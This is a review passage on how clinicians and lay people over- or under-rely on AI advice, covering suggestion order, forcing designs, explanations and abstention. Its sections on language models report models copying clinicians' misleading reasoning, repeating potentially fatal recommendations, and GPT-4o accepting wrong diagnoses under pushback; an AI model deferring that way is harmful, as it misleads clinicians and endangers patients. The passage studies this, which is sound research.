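Resisting advice helps only when the advice is wrong. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 from this work. But in one forecasting experiment, US national security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They also discounted advice from people, so their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a particular dislike of algorithms.

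The arithmetic of averaging shows why discounting can be costly. Suppose that an expert and an algorithm make independent errors with no tendency to guess too high or too low. If the expert gives the advice a weight of w, then:

expected squared error = (1 − w)² × E² + w² × A²

If the expert's and the algorithm's typical errors are both 1, an expert who ignores the algorithm's advice has an expected squared error of 1. Giving the advice a weight of 0.2 reduces this to 0.68, and weighting both equally reduces it to 0.5. The best weight for the advice is E² / (E² + A²), where E is the typical size of the expert's error and A is the typical size of the algorithm's. A weight as low as 0.2 is therefore right only if the algorithm's typical error is twice the expert's. If the expert is more accurate than the algorithm, but by less than that, an expert who gives the advice a weight of 0.2 is still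 giving it too little.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 92%, so doctors who had copied good answers from it would have scored much higher. This suggests under-reliance, but the doctors may also have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did, and so never seen some of the answers that would have helped them.

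The eardrum study provides clearer evidence, because every participant saw the right advice. In 1,530 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. In 746 of those cases, the participant's final answer was still wrong. Participants followed too much bad advice and too little good advice in the same session, so a doctor who is prone to one error may also be prone to the other.

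Professionals can also rate an AI's advice poorly and still follow it. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though people had written all of it. Radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when they were told it came from an AI. But wrong advice made both radiologists and the other doctors less accurate, whichever source they were given.

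Those radiologists relied too much on advice when making diagnoses, even though a survey of them would have suggested algorithm aversion. A radiologist can doubt a source in general and still find its claim about a particular X-ray plausible.

### Why experts sometimes distrust AI and sometimes follow it

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested professionals under different conditions.

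| Task | Could professionals recognise a single error? | Did they record their own answer first? | What the researchers measured | What professionals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming insects | Often | No | Mainly trust | Lost trust when errors appeared |
| Written breast cases | Often, if advanced | No | Reliance and confidence in the AI | Advanced residents rejected most wrong advice |
| Mammograms | With difficulty | No | Mainly reliance | Often followed wrong advice |
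| Eardrum photographs | With difficulty | Yes | Reliance | Gave up about half of their right answers after wrong advice |
| Treating an invented disease | No | No | Both | Followed the labels |
| Forecasts | No | Yes | Reliance | Gave good advice too little weight |

How professionals responded to wrong advice depended largely on whether they could recognise individual errors. Experts distrusted or rejected wrong answers about the insect photographs and written breast cases, where errors were easiest to recognise. When the evidence was ambiguous or statistical, they mostly followed the AI. The lay people in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues also followed wrong advice because they had trouble recognising errors, but they could recognise fewer than professionals to begin with.

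The forecasts are an exception. Nobody could know in advance whether the algorithm was right, yet the security professionals gave it little weight. They had already committed to an estimate, in a field where they were used to making their own judgements. Some radiologists also rarely revise a first answer. Recording an answer gives a professional something to defend, but the doctors in the eardrum study still gave up their recorded answers about half the time, probably because they had not been sure of them. A first answer probably makes people reject advice, whether right or wrong, mainly when they are confident in that answer.

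The difference between measuring trust and measuring reliance matters most for the claim that early errors make experts distrust AI. The evidence for this claim comes from an experiment in which entomologists reported how much they trusted a classifier but were not asked to rely on it. A study of reliance among physicians found no such effect. Researchers varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, and the order did not change how readily they accepted or rejected later ones, according to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Early errors may therefore lower an expert's opinion of a system without much effect on how the expert uses its next answer.

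If the ability to recognise an error depends on the particular case, years of experience should be a poor guide to who benefits from AI. In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays. They found that none of years of experience, specialism in chest imaging or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI assistance helped or harmed a radiologist. Radiologists who performed worse without AI did not consistently gain more from it.

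This is compatible with the evidence that experience reduces the influence of wrong advice, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of assistance, which also includes the benefit of right advice. An experienced radiologist may lose less when the AI is wrong but also gain less when it is right, and so benefit no more overall than a beginner. But their study was much larger than the mammography experiment, which had five readers in its most experienced group, or the breast-imaging simulation, which had ten advanced residents. A hospital that gave an AI tool only to its senior radiologists, assuming they would catch its mistakes, would be relying on the smaller studies.

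## What happens when the AI's suggestion comes before the clinician's own assessment

In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before they chose a category. In the eardrum study, participants recorded a diagnosis before they saw any advice. The order could affect the results because it helps determine whether clinicians anchor on the AI's answer or their own.

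Seeing an AI's suggestion first can change what a clinician looks for. If a radiologist reads that an AI has detected fluid around a patient's lung before she opens the X-ray, she will probably check the base of the lung first and may interpret a faint blur there as fluid. She may also spend less time on the ribs, where the AI reported nothing, and so miss a fracture. Because she examined the image herself, she may believe she reached both conclusions independently.

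If the clinician records her own reading first, the AI cannot affect her search, but she now has an answer to defend. To change it, she has to reopen a case she had finished. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compare this to the effort of returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, which found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even when the reversal led to a better result.

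The main reason to have clinicians answer first is to get two independent opinions. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20 fractures out of 100, and their misses are unrelated. On average, only four fractures are missed by both. But if the radiologist looks only where the AI points, she will miss at least the 20 that the AI missed, and if she never changes her first answer, she will still miss her own 20. She benefits from the AI's opinion only if she forms her own independently and then takes disagreements seriously.

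### Veterinary radiologists and the AI's flags

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering an AI tool for reading X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results beside the X-ray from the start. The other eight filled in all their answers for an X-ray, clicked a button to reveal the AI's results, and could then revise their answers. The researchers balanced the groups by experience, with a median of nine years in both, and by previous work labelling images for AI.

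Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded whether each of 33 findings was present, making 1,320 judgements each. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. The researchers took the right answers from earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists, counting a finding as present if at least half had reported it. They favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed, because they expected hard cases to make anchoring easier to detect.

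The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the suggestion-first group and 89% in the own-assessment-first group. Both figures are high because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of all findings, so a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" would also have agreed with it 89% of the time.

The suggestion-first group accepted 71% of the AI's flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the own-assessment-first group. When the AI had not flagged a finding, the two groups reported it about equally often, in 7% and 8% of cases.

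A finding with a score of 59% should look much like one with a score of 61%, but only the second is above the 60% threshold and has a red triangle. If radiologists report the second far more often, the triangle itself probably influenced them. Fogliato and colleagues estimated this effect with a regression that allowed for the gradual effect of the confidence score. The probability that a radiologist reported a finding jumped at the threshold by 0.24 in the suggestion-first group and by 0.11 in the own-assessment-first group.

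The own-assessment-first group's jump of 0.11 is surprisingly large, because these radiologists gave their first answers without seeing any triangles. They later added a flagged finding in only 47 of roughly 1,160 cases, or about 4%, so much of their jump probably had another cause. For example, findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see than those just below it. That would have affected the suggestion-first group too, since both groups read the same X-rays. The difference between the two jumps, 0.13, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of showing the flags early than the suggestion-first group's full jump of 0.24.

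The effect came mostly from findings that did not threaten the animal's life. The lead radiologist had classed findings as critical if they needed immediate care, and had also marked findings that radiologists could be expected to disagree on.

| Type of flagged finding | Accepted, suggestion-first | Accepted, own-assessment-first |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 65% |
| Critical | 67% | 65% |
| Non-critical | 76% | 65% |
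| Likely to divide radiologists | 73% | 64% |

There was almost no gap for findings on which radiologists usually agree. The researchers suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings and paid less attention to the flags. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so the finding needs to be tested separately. It is consistent with the other studies of professionals, who followed an AI most readily when they could not easily recognise its errors.

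The study by Fogliato and colleagues was small and used a lenient significance level of 0.1, whereas most studies use 0.05. It also tested agreement with the AI in one direction only. The p-values were 0.04 for overall agreement and 0.07 for flagged findings. Two-sided tests would roughly double both, and neither result would meet the usual standard. The difference between the jumps is stronger evidence (p below 0.01), although the method used to calculate it tends to understate uncertainty with so few participants.

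The setting also differed from a clinic. The radiologists had one image per animal and no medical history, and they knew their answers would not affect any treatment.

### First answers that radiologists seldom revised

The eight radiologists who made their own assessments first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results, equal to about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with it. At least 65 of the 70 changes moved toward the AI's answer. At this rate, the radiologist in the fracture example would miss about 19 out of 100 fractures, only one fewer than when working alone.

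Participants in the eardrum study, by contrast, changed about half of their first answers when the AI disagreed. But they had to view and diagnose every photograph again, while the veterinary radiologists could leave a completed form as it was. The veterinary AI also covered 33 findings per X-ray, many of them minor, so the radiologists had less reason to reconsider each one.

The own-assessment-first group also valued the AI less. They called it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the suggestion-first group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). They rated the statement that the AI made them faster at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 in the suggestion-first group. Yet both groups took about the same time, just over three minutes per X-ray. The own-assessment-first radiologists may have felt slowed down because they saw the AI's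 results only after finishing their own work.

Radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion first seemed to take disagreement with it more seriously. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% among those who made their own assessment first. These rates are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, they suggest a benefit of seeing the suggestion first that agreement rates don't measure, since a radiologist can keep her own answer and still have it checked because the AI disagreed.

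If two radiologists both start from the same AI output, the second reading may also give less protection against the AI's errors than a clinic might expect. The suggestion-first radiologists agreed with one another somewhat more than the own-assessment-first group did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

### When the extra agreement pays off

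Overall accuracy was 91% in the suggestion-first group, 90% in the own-assessment-first group and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are weak evidence about which order is better, because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who answered "no" to everything would have scored 93%, more than either group.

Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed just the findings that radiologists usually agree on, where the right answers are most reliable. They separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

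| Accuracy of the radiologists | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-first | 96% | 62% |
| Own-assessment-first | 94% | 66% |
| Difference in percentage points | +2 | −4 |

On these figures, seeing the suggestion first gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, the gains and losses cancel out when:

2a = 4(1 − a), so a = 2/3

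Showing the AI's suggestion first would therefore be the more accurate workflow if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the advantage would be 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The two-thirds figure is too imprecise to rely on. The two-point gain has a standard error of about 1.4, and the four-point loss has one of about 4.5, so chance could account for either. If the true gain were one standard error smaller and the true loss one standard error larger, the break-even accuracy would be about 93%. If there were no loss, showing the suggestion first would be better at any accuracy. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would respond to a less accurate AI as they did to this one, although they would probably learn to give its suggestions less weight.

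Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally serious. When the AI was right, the suggestion-first group did better because it raised fewer false alarms, reporting 4% of absent findings compared with 6%. But it missed slightly more of the findings that were present, 11% compared with 8%. Anchoring on correct flags should reduce misses, so this difference may be chance. A clinic more worried about missed disease than needless follow-up could not use the higher accuracy to justify showing suggestions first.

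### Physicians who agreed more after deciding first

Experiments with lay people have had mixed results on whether deciding first reduces reliance on an AI. In one study, physicians showed the opposite pattern to the veterinary radiologists. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a system that combines a medically trained language model with searches of the research literature. The task was to diagnose 82 difficult hormone disorders from written case reports.

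Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then again after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output alongside the case materials from the start. The researchers call the first workflow serial collaboration and the second concurrent collaboration.

| | Serial (5 specialists) | Concurrent (3 specialists) | Concurrent (3 residents) |
|---|---|---|---|
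| Correlation with PULSE | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.29 to 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| First diagnosis correct | 48% to 56% | 45% to 60% | 49% to 62% |

PULSE alone was right in 57% of cases, so neither workflow was clearly more accurate than using its first diagnosis. Huang and colleagues conclude that an AI's answer strongly sways physicians when it arrives late, while physicians who have it from the start treat it as one source among several.

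The design is too weak to establish this. The two workflows involved different people with different levels of experience, and the paper does not describe random assignment. With five people in one group and six in the other, individual habits could easily produce the gap. The correlation also appears to measure whether a physician and PULSE were right on the same cases. If so, it would count two different wrong diagnoses as agreement and would not show whether the physician had adopted PULSE's answer.

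The serial group's willingness to revise is better evidence. When a specialist's first diagnosis was wrong and differed from PULSE's, the specialist corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases. The veterinary radiologists revised far less often. The specialists, like the participants in the eardrum study, had to diagnose each case again, which may explain much of the difference. To test this, researchers would have to keep the order fixed and vary only whether people must give a new answer or may keep the old one.

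### Written cases with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians the AI's suggestion before and after they made their own assessment. The 70 participants, 39 of them residents, were physicians in the United States. They worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator by analysing each case independently, comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, and criticising both.

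In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered each case into the AI system and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first wrote their own assessment using conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their assessment into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. Everyone had an hour to complete as many of six written cases as they could. Two physicians graded each response on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had produced it.

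| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups with AI scored significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources. The AI-first group scored three points higher than the AI-second group, but this difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points, so the trial does not show that the two orders are equally good. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference.

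AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on "clinically actionable" decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps (p = 0.026). These decisions were worth four of the 19 points, so the advantage was about a third of a point per case. It was one of several secondary comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The groups scored almost the same on listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

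The 75% is the average score of the AI-second physicians' own first answers, before they used the system, and not the score of a separate control group. The rise from 75% to 82% shows how much the same people improved when they looked at a case again with the AI's help. They might have improved somewhat by looking again without it, but the trial had no group that did so. The gap between 75% and 85% does not have this problem because it is a difference between two randomly assigned groups.

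The AI-second physicians revised much more than the veterinary radiologists did. Their score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (about 36%) and fell in 12 (about 8%). Fourteen of the 43 physicians never wrote to the system beyond what the task required, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. The procedure probably encouraged revision, because the system was designed to show points of disagreement side by side and physicians had to decide whether to keep their answers.

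Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about automation bias. When the AI alone does better than physicians, a workflow that makes them follow it more will usually raise their scores. That workflow could also do more harm on cases the AI gets wrong, but the six cases in the trial contained too few AI errors to test this. The physicians also worked from written summaries that had already gathered the relevant facts, whereas with a real patient they would have to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

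### When the AI anchors on the clinician

Another weakness of the AI-second workflow was that the physician's answer influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues noticed signs of this in the transcripts and examined a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. They counted how often the system's supposedly independent analysis included all three diagnoses that an AI-second physician had initially proposed for the case. It did so in 48% of the AI-second cases, where the system had received those diagnoses, and in 3% of the AI-first cases, where it had not. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

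The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case before considering the physician's input, but it received both together. A physician who saw her diagnoses in its analysis could easily have taken this as independent confirmation, even though the system had partly copied them from her. This also complicates the comparison of the two orders, because if AI-first physicians really made better decisions, that may be partly because they received a more independent opinion.

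*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on a larger scale. The study tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases, running each configuration 20 times per case. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning that included the right diagnosis, and then with misleading reasoning that left it out. The prompts told the model to do its own analysis.

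The models' lists included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the models were given the expert's reasoning, and 5.4 points less often when they were given the misleading reasoning. The gain partly reflects copying, because a model could include the right diagnosis just by repeating the expert's list. The loss is harder to dismiss, because the models had found some of those diagnoses unaided.

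The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points with misleading reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its high reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues then tested how models responded when a clinician argued with them. They argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one.

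| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis when initially wrong | Accepted a wrong diagnosis when initially right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 at its reasoning settings | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |

GPT-4o changes its answer about equally often for good and bad arguments, so a physician who persuades it learns almost nothing about whether the argument was correct. Agreement from GPT-5 is better evidence, since it accepted correct arguments roughly four times as often as wrong ones. But it also rejected nearly three quarters of the valid corrections.

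For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own analysis before telling it what the clinician thinks. The clinician can still write down her assessment before she reads that analysis. In the AI-second workflow in Everett's trial, physicians pasted in their answers with the case. If they had pasted in only the case, both opinions could have been independent.

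Telling the model about the clinician's doubts can also help. In tests with three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

### Suggestions that change during a consultation

In a live consultation, it can be hard to tell whether the physician's answer or the AI's came first. A physician may suspect a disease after the patient's first sentence, see an AI's list of possibilities a moment later, and choose the next question with both in mind. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied this situation with 13 family physicians in Spain. Each held 20 spoken consultations with a patient simulated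 by a language model.

A second AI system listened to the conversation and kept updating a list of likely diagnoses. Physicians could see the list in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the system ran without showing them the list.

With the hidden lists, the researchers could estimate how often physicians would make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, the first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, so the visible suggestion may have caused about eight.

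Cusacovich and colleagues describe this as a possible sign of over-reliance, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). After adjustment for variation between physicians and cases, the difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are compatible with either a large effect of wrong suggestions or none.

The 40% match rate for hidden suggestions may reflect the physician's influence on the AI, whose only input was the conversation. If a physician suspected heart failure and asked mostly about breathlessness and swollen ankles, the AI received mostly evidence about heart failure. If the suspicion was wrong, the AI may have made the same mistake. When the list of suggestions was visible, it could also influence the physician's next question, and the answer could then affect the list. The researchers did not measure how the questions and suggestions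 affected each other, although their transcripts might make this possible.

Despite its wrong suggestions, the AI helped physicians overall. After adjustment, they included the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 75% of consultations when they could see the AI's list and 62% when they could not. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was about eight percentage points lower with the list, possibly because wrong suggestions drew physicians away from diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

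However, the researchers classed cases as easy or hard by how well these same physicians did on them without the AI. Cases on which the unassisted physicians did well by chance would count as easy, and the assisted physicians would then seem to do worse on them even if the list had no effect. The researchers' affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the system, and this is another reason to repeat the study independently.

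The study didn't test withholding the system's list until the physician had named a diagnosis, so it can't show whether that delay would have prevented the eight or so extra errors, or how much it would have reduced the benefit on hard cases.

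## Which measures reduce over-reliance and under-reliance

Designers can encourage users to think about a case themselves by asking for their answer before showing the AI's advice, delaying the advice, or hiding it until users ask for it. Other measures change what users know about the system, how it explains its answers, which cases it answers, or what users risk by disagreeing with it. Most of these measures target over-reliance.

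### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with online workers in the United States, on a task that needed no special training. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten.

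A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

One design had no AI. Two simple designs showed the advice and its explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it. Each participant used two randomly chosen designs, with 12 scored questions in each. The analysis covers 199 people and excludes 49 others who mostly chose ingredients that were not on the plate.

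| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who had no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. The reduction was smaller, and not significant, when the researchers counted both ingredients (26% compared with 30%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer before they see the AI's advice to having them wait for it or ask for it.

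Overall accuracy was almost the same in the simple and forcing designs, even though the forcing designs did much better when the AI was wrong. They must therefore have done worse when it was right. The size of that loss follows roughly from the table:

overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

This gives accuracies of about 72% for the simple designs and 67% for the forcing designs when the AI was right. The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If people responded in the same way to a better or worse AI, the gain and loss would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 79%, and with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. The five-point loss is imprecise because it comes from rounded averages with standard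 errors of about two points. Still, a forcing design makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use the system slightly less with the forcing designs, but these differences were not significant. However, people who reported more trust and more desire to use the system did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a design protects people from the AI's errors.

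Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thinking. Forcing designs reduced the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57% among those who scored high. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing designs might widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence for this is thin. When the advice was wrong, the share of right choices rose by 21 points in the high-scoring group and 17 in the low-scoring group. The improvement was limited to the high-scoring group only when the researchers counted both ingredients. That group also trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones and was less keen to use them.

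This experiment can't show how experts would respond. One researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such obstacles better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort. But professionals may be less willing to revise a first answer, and clinical studies of answering first had mixed results.

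### Introducing a system before people use it

Experts can recognise a system's errors but may judge it by a few unrepresentative cases, while novices may not see the errors. To help both groups, Nourani and colleagues suggest that designers hold an introductory session on the system's strengths and shortcomings, or state its accuracy and known weaknesses in a short overview. Designers could also show examples of right and wrong answers before the first real case. The researchers add that designers need to point out errors to novices and explain them. Users in the insect experiment tended to consult the explanation when they noticed an error but not when they thought the classifier was right, so an error that a novice misses won't prompt her to look more closely.

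Examples could keep experts from distrusting a tool just because it happens to make several errors early on. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and its errors occur at random. If 30 doctors each judge it by their first ten cases, about two will see three or more errors and conclude that it is at most 70% accurate. About ten will see no errors and may think it is perfect. Like the experts in the insect experiment, the two doctors who saw the most errors might keep distrusting the tool, or stop using it.

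Telling users the tool's accuracy can have the same effect as earlier experience with it. In Guo and Yang's formula for trust, a and b represent a person's attitude before the first case. A doctor who knows nothing about the tool might start with a = 1 and b = 1. If successes and failures count equally and the tool's first three answers are wrong, her estimate of its accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.20. A doctor who knows that the tool got 90 of 100 test cases right, and believes this applies to her patients, could start with a = 90 and b = 10. The same three errors would lower her estimate only from 0.90 to 0.87.

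But a strong initial belief is harmful if the tool works less well in the doctor's clinic than it did in testing. If it made 20 errors in her first 40 cases, she would still put its accuracy at 79%. Badly chosen examples can also mislead. A demonstration with five right answers and five wrong ones may teach users what errors look like, but it also suggests that the system is wrong half the time. Designers should therefore state the real error rate alongside the examples.

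Nourani and colleagues did not test their proposals. None of the experiments described here tests all of them together, but several include some of them. Skitka's students followed the aid in most conflicts even though she had warned them that it could fail. Information about how well an adviser had been tested influenced the West Point cadets but not the young members of the public. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to the explanation made no significant difference.

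Novices can't tell from a system's accuracy which of its answers to reject. Examples would help only if they taught novices to recognise errors in new cases. Experts need less teaching, so the same introduction could help them mainly by keeping them from judging the system too soon.

### Explanations that make answers easier to check

Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, solving a maze can take minutes, but checking a route that someone has drawn takes seconds. If checking takes as much knowledge as solving, an explanation may only make a wrong answer more persuasive, as it seems to have done for the lay people who judged moles.

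Two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* used tasks in which people could check the AI's suggestions with ordinary skills. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar. The suggestions came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people think for themselves, reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. For tasks like these, leaving out part of the explanation seems to have made checking harder without making people more careful.

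Radiologists have the knowledge to check much more complicated reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

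The table counts only the first diagnosis in the ranked list. The ranges show that radiologists behaved differently depending on whether the explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
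| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The figures fit this conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone, because radiologists in those two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. The reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers, and so to have reduced under-reliance more than over-reliance.

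GPT-4 also got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. This could account for much of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups of radiologists. Among the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It did have one in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness (p = 0.016), so the evidence that the explanation itself helps is mixed.

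Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list of five diagnoses. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people overlook diagnoses that are not on it. But the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, while the diagnosis given with step-by-step reasoning was wrong in four. Radiologists might have made some of the additional errors without advice too.

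The pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience. But in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, written explanations gave physicians no advantage over predictions alone. One reason may be that the language model in that study had to justify a diagnosis it was given, whereas GPT-4 in the radiology study reasoned its way to its own diagnosis. However, the two studies also differed in their tasks and doctors.

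### Letting the AI decline to answer

An AI can reduce over-reliance by declining to answer some cases, a practice called abstention, because users can't follow wrong advice it withholds. Suppose an AI would answer 80 out of 100 cases correctly. If it declines 20 cases, half of which it would have got wrong, it gives ten wrong answers instead of 20, and its accuracy on the cases it answers rises to 87.5%. Users must then handle the 20 declined cases alone, and a novice may need help with exactly those cases.

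Abstention could also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned who had been right.

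For 242 participants, the AI declined to advise on two of the decisions. The researchers told them that it deliberately gave advice only when it would be useful. The other 213 received advice on every decision. The researchers chose the declined decisions at random and made all the advice correct, so abstaining did not improve the remaining advice. In the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's own choice, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

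They classed as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016), but the fall among everyone else was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy made no difference to the effect. A confident amateur may therefore respond more like these "experts" than a modest specialist would.

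Having the AI sometimes decline to answer seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in its advice. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance before the AI first declined was similar in the group that always received advice (57%) and the group that sometimes did not (61%). It then fell to 41% in the first group and rose to 67% in the second. These figures come from small numbers of decisions.

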